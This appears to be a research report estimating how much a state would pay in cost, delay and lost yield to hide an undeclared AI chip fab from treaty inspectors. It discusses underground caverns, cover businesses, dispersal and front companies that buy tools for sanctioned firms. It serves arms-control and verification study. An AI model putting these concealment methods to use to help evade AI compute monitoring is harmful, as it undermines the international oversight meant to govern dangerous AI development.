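# How much hiding a chip fab would add in cost and delay, and take away in yield

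## What a chip fab needs and what hiding it would change

A chip fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A handful of fabs make the chips that train and run the largest AI systems, which is why several proposals for international agreements on AI would put fabs under supervision. A state that joined such an agreement and meant to break it would need AI chips that the inspectors did not know about. It could divert them from monitored stocks or make them in a fab that it never declared. Hiding that fab would probably add to its cost and building time and reduce its yield, the share of its chips that work. Nobody has publicly identified a large clandestine fab, so any estimate of these effects has to rest on indirect evidence.

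### From wafer to AI chip

Chipmaking starts with a design. Engineers describe the circuit, and software turns the description into a physical layout for one fab's process. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that this work takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip. A mask maker then writes the layout onto photomasks, which work like stencils.

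The wafers, usually 300 millimetres across, go through the same cycle many times. One machine deposits a thin layer of material. Another coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine shines ultraviolet light onto the coating through a photomask. Developing the coating leaves a pattern of gaps, and etching removes the material beneath them. Between these steps, other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat, clean it and inspect it for defects. The early layers form transistors, the switches that do the computing, and the later ones form the metal wiring that connects them. The whole process takes hundreds of steps and is almost fully automated. The industry calls each of these machines a "tool".

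A finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles called dies. The wafers usually go to a different site, where machines cut them into dies, test the dies and package the good ones. For an AI chip, packaging also means joining the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. Nvidia's H100, for example, has six stacks around the processor.

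The memory comes from a separate kind of fab. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count only three firms that make it, and note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging. The operator of a hidden processor fab would therefore also need a stockpile of memory or a second hidden plant to make it, and somewhere to do the packaging.

Fabs differ by node, the generation of their process. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits, but the number no longer matches any length on the chip. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, compare these names to the "4G" and "5G" of mobile networks. Most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm node. Fabs also differ in their lithography machines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells, print finer patterns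 in fewer passes than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

Yield is the share of dies on finished wafers that work. It usually starts low for a new process and rises as engineers trace the causes of defects. The ramp is the period in which a new fab brings its output and yield up to the planned levels. Early yields vary widely. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reported early yields of 10–20% for Samsung's first 3 nm process and 60–80% for TSMC's, a gap of at least 40 percentage points, even though both firms worked openly and had foreign suppliers and decades of experience. A modest effect of concealment could easily be too small to distinguish from this variation.

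Draft agreements on AI measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A fab's output in this unit is a product of five numbers:

H100e per month = wafer starts per month × dies per wafer × yield × share of dies that survive packaging × H100e per working chip

An imaginary fab starts 1,000 wafers a month, each with 60 large dies. If the yield is 50%, 90% of the good dies survive packaging and each chip is half as fast as an H100, the fab makes 13,500 H100e a month. Cutting the yield to 25% reduces output to 6,750 H100e, as halving the number of wafers would, but the state has still paid for the whole plant.

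### What the plant has to provide

The features on a modern chip are far smaller than a speck of dust, so a fab constantly filters and recirculates its air. Its floors have to be still because a lithography tool must align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres, and vibration from traffic or pumps can disturb that alignment. A fab also needs a large, steady power supply because a brief dip in voltage can ruin wafers partway through a process that takes weeks or months.

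A fab rinses wafers between steps in water much purer than drinking water, and it must treat the used water, which carries chemicals. It also needs a steady supply of specialised gases, some of them toxic or flammable.

Chipmaking tools come from only a few suppliers, whose engineers often install and service them. The staff are at least as hard to replace as the tools. Grunewald and Phenicie list equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, which people gain only through years of work in fabs, among the inputs that limit China's chip industry. A state can pay for a building faster than it can train people to work out why an etching step has started to drift.

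### Three forms of concealment

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a state might hide a data centre: put it underground, disguise it as another kind of facility, or spread the computing among smaller sites. The same three apply to a fab, but less well. Dust and vibration that a data centre can tolerate would stop a fab, and wafers have to be physically moved between sites, whereas data centres can share work over a network. The discussion of each method below is inferred from how fabs work.

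Building a fab underground makes it harder to supply air, power and water and, above all, to remove heat, because large amounts of each must pass through shafts and tunnels. Rock can provide a foundation with little vibration, but fans and pumps on the same rock could transmit vibration to the lithography tools. Fabs also typically have one wide production floor with service levels above and below, a shape that is expensive to excavate. Most of these difficulties add to capital cost and building time.

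A cover facility hides chip production in a building with a plausible declared purpose. It avoids excavation, but the declared business has to account for the power, water, gases, tool deliveries and experienced chip engineers. A business close to chipmaking would account for more of these, but inspectors would also visit that kind of business first. If the state converts a building meant for other work, the floors and air handling may not meet the needs of the process, which would reduce yield.

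Dispersal means splitting one production line among several sites. The line is hard to divide into stages because each wafer returns to the same types of tool dozens of times. Either wafers would travel repeatedly between sites, with extra handling and delay on every trip, or each site would need its own set of tools, many of which would stand idle for part of the day. Every site would also need its own clean air, pure water and gas supply. Engineers tracing the cause of a defect would have to follow it from site to site. Packaging is easy to separate, since the open industry already does it elsewhere.

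### Why treaties raise the question

The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Under Article VI, an international agency would monitor AI chip plants and key inputs, and would track each new chip until it reached a declared data centre. Monitoring would cover the processor, memory, testing, packaging and assembly. AI chip production would stop at any plant the agency could not monitor. One stated aim is that "unmonitored supply chains are not established", which amounts to a ban on hidden fabs.

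The draft would also bar parties from selling or transferring chipmaking equipment without the agency's approval, with no presumption of approval even for sales between parties. Under Article X, the agency could call a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host state would have to grant access within 24 hours. A later version of the text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds a power to limit total annual production of AI chips. This is meant to stop a party from building up spare capacity that would allow a "rapid breakout", a rush to develop dangerous AI after leaving the agreement.

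Other proposals are less complete. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs and two would cap output. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists surveillance of industrial construction for signs of new fabs.

How might a state get around such rules? Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sets out the possibilities. There are three ways to produce chips secretly:

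- under-report the output of declared machines;
- run undeclared machines inside a declared fab;
- build an undeclared fab.

The alternative is to divert existing chips from data centres, storage, shipments, or sites that are supposed to destroy them. Baker proposes countering an undeclared fab with satellites and other national intelligence, monitoring of fab suppliers' sales, and challenge inspections. Perimeter checks and meters on the machines would help against the first two methods, but they are useless against an undeclared fab until someone knows where it is.

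A hidden fab would have to do better than diverting chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *additional research for plan a* quotes the group's estimate for a Chinese effort that began a year before a US–Chinese deal. It could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for detection. The imaginary fab above would need about nine years to make that many. The group reports "substantial uncertainty" about its modelling of covert projects. A hidden fab would, however, keep producing chips after the diverted ones had aged.

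Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert fab is not feasible today, at least for frontier AI chips, but feasibility is a separate question from cost, delay and yield.

### The concealment penalty and the sanctions penalty

The concealment penalty is the extra cost, extra time or lost yield of a hidden fab compared with an open fab (one built without concealment) that has the same process and planned capacity and is built by the same state. The comparison is within the same state because a state that wants to hide a fab may already be cut off from foreign suppliers, which would hurt its open fabs too.

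Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open fab with full access to suppliers reaches a yield of 70%. An open fab in a state under sanctions reaches 40%, and a hidden fab in that state reaches 30%. The gap between the hidden fab and the unrestricted one is 40 points:

(70 − 40) from sanctions + (40 − 30) from concealment = 40

Comparing the hidden fab directly with TSMC would overstate the concealment penalty by a factor of four. The same subtraction works for cost and time.

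The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, and how the chipmaker SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have bought older DUV machines and repurposed them for AI chips. SMIC is a known company, so this handicap comes from sanctions rather than from hiding. But some of SMIC's lag behind TSMC comes from inexperience and from restrictions that predate the broad US controls of October 2022. SMIC reached volume production at 7 nm in 2023, five years after TSMC, and more than four of those years had passed before the broad controls began.

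How much of the extra price and delay of obtaining tools secretly counts as a concealment penalty depends on whether the state could buy them openly for a declared fab. A treaty party in good standing could get approval to buy tools for a declared fab but not for a hidden one, so the extra price and delay would all count. A state under a full embargo could not buy them openly for either fab, so the price and delay common to both would be due to sanctions, and only what secrecy adds would count as a concealment penalty.

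### What evidence exists

The best figures come from fabs built openly, whose owners publish prices and schedules. A modern fab takes about three years and $10 billion to build, according to figures that Grunewald and Phenicie cite. These measurements cover only the baseline, without the effects of hiding a fab. Fabs under export controls help us estimate the penalty from sanctions.

There is little evidence on secrecy within the chip industry. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) relays a Reuters investigation which reported that former ASML engineers, working under fake names, built a Chinese prototype EUV machine using parts from older ASML machines. The case suggests that a state can keep specialists working in secret for a time, but it covers the development of only one tool and provides no similar project done openly with which to compare cost or speed.

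The remaining evidence comes from other hidden industries, mainly nuclear programmes. Baker reviews four states where international inspectors investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main prompt in Syria, North Korea and Iran, while inspectors in Iraq had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. These cases are more useful for understanding how hidden facilities are discovered than for estimating the cost of hiding them, and they exclude sites that nobody has found.

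Any estimate of the concealment penalty will mix these sources, so the analyst should label each number as measured, inferred or assumed. A measured number comes from the records of a real plant. An inferred number is derived from measured ones by stated reasoning, such as by applying the cost of excavating rock to the floor area of a fab. An assumed number is a judgement with no data behind it, and should be given as a range.

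## Setting the baseline: what an open fab costs and how long it takes

An open fab costs about $160 million to build per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity at 28 nm, an older node common in cars and industrial equipment, and $400–600 million at the newest nodes. It reaches volume production roughly two and a half to four years after construction begins. These ranges are so wide that using the wrong open fab as the baseline could produce an error larger than the cost or delay that hiding adds.

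### Capital cost

The simplest way to compare fabs of different sizes is to divide the investment by the planned monthly capacity. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, gives a good figure for older processes. TSMC originally planned to spend about $7 billion for a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month at 22 and 28 nm. In 2022 it raised this to $8.6 billion for 55,000 wafers a month and added a 12/16 nm process (TSMC, *DENSO to Take Minority Stake in JASM*, 2022). Both plans come to about $156 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. The trade newspaper DIGITIMES later put the total investment at ¥1.3 trillion, or about $8.3 billion, so the budget seems to have held.

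A 7 nm fab is harder to price, but it matters more here because SMIC can make chips at that node without EUV machines. TSMC's *JASM Set to Expand in Kumamoto Japan* (2024) announced a second Kumamoto fab, with processes at the site reaching down to 6/7 nm. The two fabs together would cost more than $20 billion and start more than 100,000 wafers a month. Subtracting the first fab leaves about $11.4 billion for 45,000 wafers a month, or roughly $250 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. This is a loose inference, since both totals were minimums and the second fab might have run some older processes too. It can't be checked against the finished plant because, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the second fab will now make 3 nm chips, starting in 2028. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* cites an older estimate of at least the same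 order, from the head of GlobalFoundries, who in 2017 expected a 7 nm fab to cost $10–12 billion.

For newer nodes, the most useful figures come from consultants' models. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion at TSMC's 5 nm node and $28–30 billion at its 2 nm node and the one after, or $320 million and $560–600 million per 1,000 wafers a month. Morphy, in *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*, reports that the consultancy IBS also puts a 2 nm fab of this size at about $28 billion, and a 3 nm fab at $8 billion less, or about $400 million per 1,000 wafers a month.

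TSMC's Arizona fabs look far more expensive than the consultants' figures suggest. In late 2022 TSMC expected to spend about $40 billion on the first two, which would make just over 600,000 wafers a year at 4 and 3 nm (TSMC 2022). That is $800 million per 1,000 wafer starts a month, against an average of about $360 million in the consultants' figures for 5 and 3 nm. American construction prices explain only part of the gap. A fab building costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, but tools cost much the same everywhere. If the building accounts for a quarter of the total, doubling its price raises the total by only a quarter, to about $450 million. The Arizona Technology Council reports that TSMC also gave each Arizona fab a cleanroom twice the usual size. Doubling the cost of the building again to allow for this brings the estimate to $630 million. The rest of the gap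 may be room for expansion, or items that the consultants leave out. The Arizona figure is best treated as an upper limit.

Some published totals include operating costs. The consultancy BCG estimates $35–43 billion for a leading-edge fab completed in 2026, but this covers ten years of ownership, including power, materials and maintenance. Comparing it with the construction cost of a hidden fab would understate how much hiding adds.

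### How the cost divides

Semiconductor Digest reports figures from Exyte, an engineering firm that has worked on close to 300 fabs. A large modern fab costs more than $20 billion, of which $4–6 billion pays for the facility. Most of the rest buys about 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections to power, water, gases, exhaust and other services. On these figures, the facility accounts for 20–30% of the capital cost and the tools for 70–80%.

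The proportions seem to be similar for older processes. In the McKinsey Global Institute's model of a 28 nm fab in Taiwan, equipment accounts for about 35% of the lifetime cost of a wafer and construction for 10–15%, so construction is 22–30% of the two combined. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) gives an older and wider estimate of construction's share, 20–40%.

Air handling, exhaust and ultrapure water systems account for nearly two-thirds of the facility's cost, according to an analysis that Quartz cites. The concrete and steel structure accounts for the rest. If the facility is 20–30% of the fab's total cost, these services make up about 13–20% of the total and the structure 7–10%. For a 3 nm fab at $400 million per 1,000 wafer starts, that means $280–320 million for tools, $53–80 million for services and $27–40 million for the structure.

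### From groundbreaking to full output

Builders first level the site and lay foundations that keep vibration away from the tools. They put up and enclose the shell, then fit it out with the cleanroom and its pipes, ducts and cables. Installers bring in the tools, connect them and check each one. Engineers then run trial wafers and adjust the process until it meets its specification, which is called qualification. The fab starts volume production and begins its ramp only after qualification. The stages overlap, because tools can go into one part of a building while crews are still working on another.

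TSMC finished its first fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto at almost the same time, although it had started the Arizona one a year earlier. Construction in Arizona began in April 2021, according to a company fact sheet copied on the industry forum SemiWiki. The first tools arrived in December 2022. TSMC's chief executive told investors that the fab began making engineering wafers, which test the process, in April 2024 (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Volume production began in the last quarter of that year according to TSMC's 2024 annual report, or in early 2025 according to *Epilogue* (2026), a case study of the project.

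Builders broke ground on TSMC's Kumamoto fab in April 2022 and finished at the end of 2023, DIGITIMES reports. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Begins Semiconductor Mass Production at Kumamoto Plant in Japan* reports that trial production ran from February to November 2024 and mass production began in December.

| Milestone | Arizona, first fab (4 nm) | Kumamoto, first fab (12–28 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | April 2021 | April 2022 |
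| Building milestone | First tools arrive, December 2022 | Building complete, December 2023 |
| Trial wafers start | April 2024 | February 2024 |
| Volume production starts | October–December 2024 | December 2024 |
| Construction start to trial wafers | 36 months | 22 months |
| Construction start to volume production | 42–44 months | 32 months |

Both projects took 20 months to reach the building milestone, so the shell alone does not explain why Arizona was slow. Most of the extra time came between the first tools and the first wafers, a gap of 16 months. In Kumamoto, trial production began only about two months after the builders finished, so installers must have been moving tools in before then. *Epilogue* attributes the first delay in Arizona to a shortage of workers. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* adds that few American builders have experience with such projects, and that mechanical,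 electrical and plumbing systems have often arrived late even when companies ordered them well in advance.

But the two fabs also run different processes. A 4 nm process has more steps than a 12–28 nm one and uses EUV machines, so some of the 10–12-month gap would probably have remained if TSMC had built both fabs in Japan. Elapsed months are still a better measure than reported delays, which depend on the schedule chosen. TSMC's annual report counts the Arizona fab as early, while *Epilogue* counts it as about a year late.

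Wider surveys give a better idea of what is normal. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reproduces Exyte's figures for the typical time from the start of construction until a fab can begin processing wafers: 13 months in Taiwan, 16 in Singapore and Malaysia, and 24 in the United States and Europe. Before construction can start, design and permits take another 6 months in Taiwan and 14 in the United States. The McKinsey Global Institute gives 12–16 months of construction for both Taiwan and mainland China.

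VerWey's historical data suggest that these figures are fairly optimistic. The 635 new fabs in his sample, built between 1990 and 2020, took an average of 682 days, or 22 months, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. For 2010–2020 the averages were 642 days in Taiwan, 675 in China and 918 in the United States. The Chinese average is 6–10 months longer than McKinsey's range. VerWey's sample probably includes many projects that ran late or waited for customers, whereas the consultants describe what an experienced builder usually achieves. His average is a reasonable central value for the baseline, with the consultants' figures as the fast end.

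The ramp is less well documented. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) cites a Nikkei report that a fab can need up to a year after tool installation to qualify its lines and ramp. TSMC's first Arizona fab has taken longer. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, still described it as ramping in July 2026, at least 19 months after volume production began. Its yields matched those in Taiwan from early on, so low yield is unlikely to explain the slow ramp.

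Commercial schedules also include long waits. TSMC had started building its second Arizona fab by December 2022 and finished construction by April 2026, but Chen reports that tool installation would not start until the last quarter of 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) confirms that the target for volume production is the second half of 2027, at least four and a half years after work began. Intel moved the start of production at its Ohio site from 2025 to 2030, amid financial trouble. Neither project is a sensible baseline, because a government in a hurry to make AI chips would not wait for customers or better earnings.

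### Why small fabs cost more per wafer

A hidden fab would probably be much smaller than these. A chip plant has to be very large before its unit costs come close to the lowest achievable. *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis*, in American Affairs, reports that TSMC rates operating costs as high in its "mini-fabs", which start processing about 10,000 wafers a month, medium in its "mega-fabs" (about 25,000) and low in its "giga-fabs" (more than 100,000). Wafers also take longer to pass through a mini-fab, and engineers there learn more slowly because they process fewer of them.

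Much of the capital penalty comes from tools that a fab cannot buy in fractions. For each type of tool, the number required is:

Tools of one type = (wafer starts per month × passes per wafer ÷ passes one tool can make per month), rounded up, + spares

Suppose that one EUV machine can make 90,000 passes a month and that each wafer needs 15, both invented numbers. One machine can then handle 6,000 wafer starts a month, so a fab with 30,000 needs five machines and perhaps a spare. BCG gives a price of more than $150 million per machine. At $150 million each, the six machines cost $900 million, or $30 million per 1,000 monthly wafer starts. A fab with 1,000 wafer starts a month needs one machine, which stands idle five-sixths of the time, and a spare if production is to continue during repairs. Those two machines cost $300 million per 1,000 monthly wafer starts, ten times as much as in the larger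 fab.

Few tools waste as much money in a small fab as an EUV machine. By Exyte's figures, the average tool costs about $7–8 million, a twentieth of the price of an EUV machine. The waste is greatest for tools that are both expensive and fast, because a cheap tool costs little to leave idle and a slow one stays busy even in a small fab. DUV lithography machines are also expensive, so a fab that avoids EUV still has the problem, but less severely. Parts of the water, exhaust and power systems also have a minimum practical size.

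Public data do not show how these effects add up across a whole fab. Engineers who estimate the cost of chemical plants often assume that cost rises with capacity raised to a power of about 0.6, and the same form can serve here:

Cost of fab = cost of reference fab × (capacity ÷ reference capacity)^b

If b is between 0.6 and 0.8, a fab with 5,000 wafer starts a month costs 1.6–2.5 times as much per wafer start as a reference fab with 50,000, and a fab with 1,000 costs 2.2–4.8 times as much. The exponent is an assumption. The only available check is to compare the two versions of the Kumamoto plan, between which capacity rose by 22% and cost by 23%. The added 12/16 nm process may also have affected the cost, but economies of scale may be weak at that size and matter mainly for much smaller fabs.

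At $250 million per 1,000 monthly wafer starts, a 7 nm fab with 5,000 wafer starts a month would cost $1.25 billion. The scale adjustment raises this to $2.0–3.1 billion. The higher range is the right baseline for a hidden fab of this size, because using $1.25 billion would count costs that any small fab has to bear as costs of secrecy.

### Which open fab to compare with

A state with full access to foreign tools and engineers can use the figures for Taiwan, Japan or the United States, whichever has the construction industry most like its own. It should not count the time saved on permits as an advantage of hiding, because a government that can waive permits for a secret fab can also waive them for an open one.

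For a Chinese project, the baseline should instead be an open Chinese fab built under export controls. China's construction industry is fast, but VerWey notes that foreign firms such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC owned most of the large advanced fabs in his Chinese data. Those firms could buy whatever tools they needed. Chinese firms lost that freedom under the American controls, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own in 2023. Grunewald and Phenicie point out that even the 7 nm phone chip Huawei launched that year was made with foreign tools. Some Chinese projects still appear to move quickly. *Fab Tracker February 2026* (2026) lists an expansion in Shanghai by the memory maker CXMT, with tools arriving in the second half of 2026 and production ramping up in 2027.

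The Chinese costs in the table below start from the Kumamoto figures, split 75% for tools and 25% for the facility. The low end halves the cost of the facility and cuts the cost of tools by 40%, for a fab that can use cheaper domestic or second-hand machines. The high end leaves the facility unchanged and raises the cost of tools by 50%, for a fab that has to pay middlemen or buy more machines because each is less productive. Both adjustments to tool costs are assumptions. The construction time ranges from McKinsey's 12 months to VerWey's 22, plus an assumed delay of up to 6 months for late tools.

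These costs and timelines don't fit a state with no chip industry. BCG finds that experienced firms build faster and more cheaply, but lose some of this advantage on their first major fab in a new region. TSMC still needed three and a half years in Arizona, even though it brought a working process and *Epilogue* counts 115 chip-related companies there in 2019. A newcomer would also have to obtain or develop a process, which could take longer than building the fab.

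| Quantity | Full access to suppliers | China under export controls | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cost per 1,000 wafer starts a month, 28 nm | $160 million | $90–220 million | Measured (Kumamoto); Chinese range inferred, with assumed tool prices |
| The same, 7 nm | $250 million | $140–340 million | Inferred, with assumed tool prices for China |
| The same, 5 nm / 3 nm / 2 nm | $320 million / $400 million / $560–600 million; up to $800 million in the US | No estimate | Inferred from consultants' models and the Arizona plan |
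| Share of cost: tools / services / structure | 70–80% / 13–20% / 7–10% | Same | Inferred; assumed for China |
| Design and permits before construction | 6–14 months | 6–14 months | Inferred from Exyte's figures; assumed for China |
| Construction start to first wafers | Taiwan 13–21 months, Kumamoto 22, US 24–36 | 12–28 months, central value 22 | Measured and consultants' figures; upper end for China assumed |
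| First wafers to volume production | 6–10 months | 6–12 months | Measured (Arizona, Kumamoto); assumed for China |
| Volume production to full capacity | 12–24 months | 12–24 months | Assumed, guided by Arizona |
| Cost multiplier for a small fab, relative to 50,000 wafer starts | 10,000: 1.4–1.9; 5,000: 1.6–2.5; 1,000: 2.2–4.8 | Same | Assumed |

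## Estimating the added capital cost

Hiding a fab can raise the price of its building and its tools, and splitting it among several sites means buying more of both. The effect on the total depends on how much of an open fab's cost each part makes up:

Cost ratio = building share × building multiplier + tool share × tool multiplier + duplicated equipment

The cost ratio is the cost of the hidden fab divided by the cost of the matching open fab. Each multiplier is the price for the hidden fab divided by the price for the open fab. "Building" covers the structure and its services, such as air handling and pure water. "Duplicated equipment" is the cost of the extra equipment a split production line needs, as a fraction of the open fab's cost.

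Suppose that the building accounts for 25% of an open fab's cost and the tools for 75%, which is about the middle of the published range. If the building costs three times as much as usual and the tools cost the same:

0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5

The fab costs 50% more. If the state also pays 1.5 times the normal price for its tools:

0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.875

The 50% mark-up on tools adds 37.5% to the cost of the fab. The building would have to cost 2.5 times as much as usual to add the same amount. Tool prices therefore usually matter more than the cost of building in rock, and an analyst with limited time should spend most of it on how the state would get its tools. The main exception is a state that makes its own tools and can supply a hidden fab at the normal price, in which case almost all of the added cost would come from the building.

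### Going underground

Nobody has published the cost of an underground fab, so an estimate has to start from other large caverns. The state developer JTC built Singapore's Jurong Rock Caverns 130 metres below the seabed to store oil. Amberg Engineering's *Jurong Rock Cavern* gives a cost of S$950 million and about 3 million cubic metres of excavation, while the journalist Lim (2014) reports 3.5 million cubic metres. At 2014 exchange rates, that is US$220–250 per cubic metre. If we assume construction prices have risen by 40–60% since then, the cost today would be about $300–400 per cubic metre.

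Singapore's prime minister, Lee (2014), said in *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Official Opening of the Jurong Rock* that the caverns cost about 30% more per unit of oil than reclaiming land for storage. That 1.3 ratio is a poor building multiplier for a fab, because reclaiming land from the sea makes the surface option unusually expensive, which narrows the gap, and because oil, unlike a fab, needs little more than a sealed cavity.

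The Long-Baseline Neutrino Facility (LBNF) is a closer match. Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, is installing particle detectors in new caverns at a former gold mine in South Dakota. The US Department of Energy's budget document *FY 2027 Request Narrative HEP* lists minimum requirements that include three caverns with a total volume of about 192,000 cubic metres, 16,000 square metres of concrete floor and 10 MW of power. Contractors had to remove about 800,000 tons of rock for the caverns and tunnels, according to *Flagship Neutrino Project Working to Keep Costs Within Cap* (Thomas, 2020). That is roughly 260,000 cubic metres.

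Neidballa (2023), in *Fermi Long Baseline Neutrino Facility (LBNF)*, a manager for the main contractor, gives the value of three pieces of work:

- $205 million for the contractor's services and preparatory work;
- $204 million for excavation;
- $150 million for fitting out the caverns with power, cooling and other services.

Excavation alone at LBNF comes to about $800 per cubic metre, and excavation with the preparatory work to about $1,600. These rates are two to five times Jurong's. The LBNF caverns are nearly a mile down, which explains part of the difference. According to Fermilab, crews had to take their machinery apart, lower it through a narrow shaft and reassemble it. Much of the preparatory work went into equipment for lifting rock to the surface. A fab would have no reason to go so deep, but a new site would have to dig shafts, which the mine already had. Jurong's costs are a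 reasonable low estimate and LBNF's a reasonable high one.

Underground data centres are probably no better a comparison than either, because many of them occupy old mines or bunkers, so their owners paid for little new excavation.

A 7 nm fab with 5,000 wafer starts a month would cost $2.0–3.1 billion if built openly. At $2.5 billion, the building would account for about $625 million. If the hidden version needs a cleanroom of 10,000 square metres, 20 metres of height to fit the service levels above and below it, and half as much space again for utilities and tunnels, the excavation would total 300,000 cubic metres, slightly more than LBNF's. It would cost $90–120 million at Jurong's rates and $240–480 million at LBNF's. On the same assumptions, a fab with ten times the capacity would need about as much excavation as Jurong, so Jurong's lower rates would suit it better.

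The shape of the caverns also affects the cost. *LBNF/DUNE-US Project Update* (Mossey, 2022) lists each detector cavern as 145 metres long, 20 metres wide and 28 metres high. That is tall enough for a fab, but the floor covers only 2,900 square metres. The imaginary fab would need four such caverns connected by tunnels, whereas an open fab would have one wide floor. Fewer, wider caverns would need stronger roof support, which would probably raise the price per cubic metre.

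The cost of services is harder to estimate. Fermilab's *September 2025 Project Update* (2025) lists the caverns, cranes and wall supports under excavation, and electricity, ventilation, chilled water and fire protection under a later fit-out project, so an excavation price leaves out most of what makes a cavern usable. At LBNF, the fit-out makes up about a quarter of the combined value of the three contracts, compared with nearly two-thirds for services in an ordinary fab building.

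For the imaginary fab, services would cost about $415 million above ground and more below it, where air, water and heat have to pass through tunnels. LBNF's minimum requirements include a cooling tower that can reject 7 MW and a route for 200,000 cubic feet of exhaust air a minute, even though its detectors, unlike a fab, give off no toxic process gases. An increase of 20–100%, or $80–415 million, in the cost of services seems plausible, but this range is an assumption.

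The building multiplier is then:

Building multiplier = 1 + (excavation + extra services) ÷ normal building cost

With the low figures this is 1 + (90 + 80) ÷ 625, or about 1.3. With the high figures it is 1 + (480 + 415) ÷ 625, or about 2.4. Both estimates include the full cost of an ordinary structure, because the fab would still need floors and frames inside the caverns.

Underground projects also tend to exceed their budgets. Singapore's trade minister gave a budget of S$700 million in *Minister Lim Hng Kiang at the Ground-breaking Ceremony of the Jurong Rock* (Lim, 2007), but the same storage capacity eventually cost S$950 million, 36% more. *Singapore underground storage launch delayed to 2013* reports that the main contract alone was worth S$890 million, so most of the increase had appeared before the main construction began. The original budget was too low for the job, which is a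 reason to be wary of early estimates even for projects that later go smoothly.

LBNF's costs grew as well. Thomas reports that expected spending on civil construction had risen by $300 million by 2020, as engineers completed the design. Rameika (2026), in *HEP to DPF*, reports that construction at the project's other site, at Fermilab, came in at twice the cost planned in 2023. The cost of the whole project has risen even more, but that total includes detectors and a shortfall in foreign contributions, so it is a poor guide to the cost of digging.

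If the extra cost of the imaginary fab overran by 36%, the high building multiplier would rise from 2.4 to about 3. If the extra cost doubled, the multiplier would be about 3.9. Open fabs can overrun too, but TSMC's first Kumamoto fab roughly kept to its budget, so it is fair to count most of an underground overrun as part of the concealment penalty.

If hiding the fab multiplies the cost of the building by 1.3–3 and tools cost the same as usual, the whole fab would cost 8–50% more. The $2.5 billion fab would then cost $2.7–3.75 billion. Doubling the extra cost would bring it to about $4.3 billion.

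### Using a cover facility

A state that puts a fab in an existing building avoids excavation and some construction. The saving is small, because the structure accounts for only 7–10% of a fab's cost, or $175–250 million for the imaginary fab. The state could save the same amount by converting the building openly, so the building multiplier for a cover facility should not go below 1.

Conversion could easily cost more than the structure is worth, since little in an ordinary warehouse would suit a fab. A factory that already made displays or older chips would need much less work. No published figures cover such a conversion, so the building multiplier of 1–1.5 is an assumption. The upper value covers the full cost of a normal building plus another 50% for demolition and reinforcement.

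The cover business is an extra cost that the basic formula leaves out:

Net cost of cover = cost of the declared business − what that business is worth to the state anyway

If the cover is a declared 28 nm fab with 5,000 wafer starts a month, it would cost $1.3–2.0 billion, based on the Kumamoto price of about $160 million per 1,000 wafer starts and the adjustment for small fabs. That is at least half the cost of the hidden fab. If the state wanted a 28 nm fab anyway, the net cost might be close to zero, and the two lines could share some utilities. A light industrial business might cost only $125 million, or 5% of the hidden fab's cost, but it would explain much less of the power, gas and water use. A range of 5–50% covers most of these possibilities.

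The nearest real examples come from export controls. American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to organisations on the US government's Entity List. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Pengjin High-Tech, a Chinese start-up that was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. Pengjin was not listed, so it could import nearly all the tools that PXW could not. Patel and colleagues suspect that the two firms would share the tools, but they infer this from the location and from Huawei's control of such firms.

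Pengjin's declared business gives it legal cover for purchases, but its buildings are visible in satellite images, so the case is better evidence about the cost of tools than about the cost of disguising a factory. It suggests that a company with a credible reason to own chip tools can buy them directly from the manufacturer, which may be worth more to a violator than any saving on the building.

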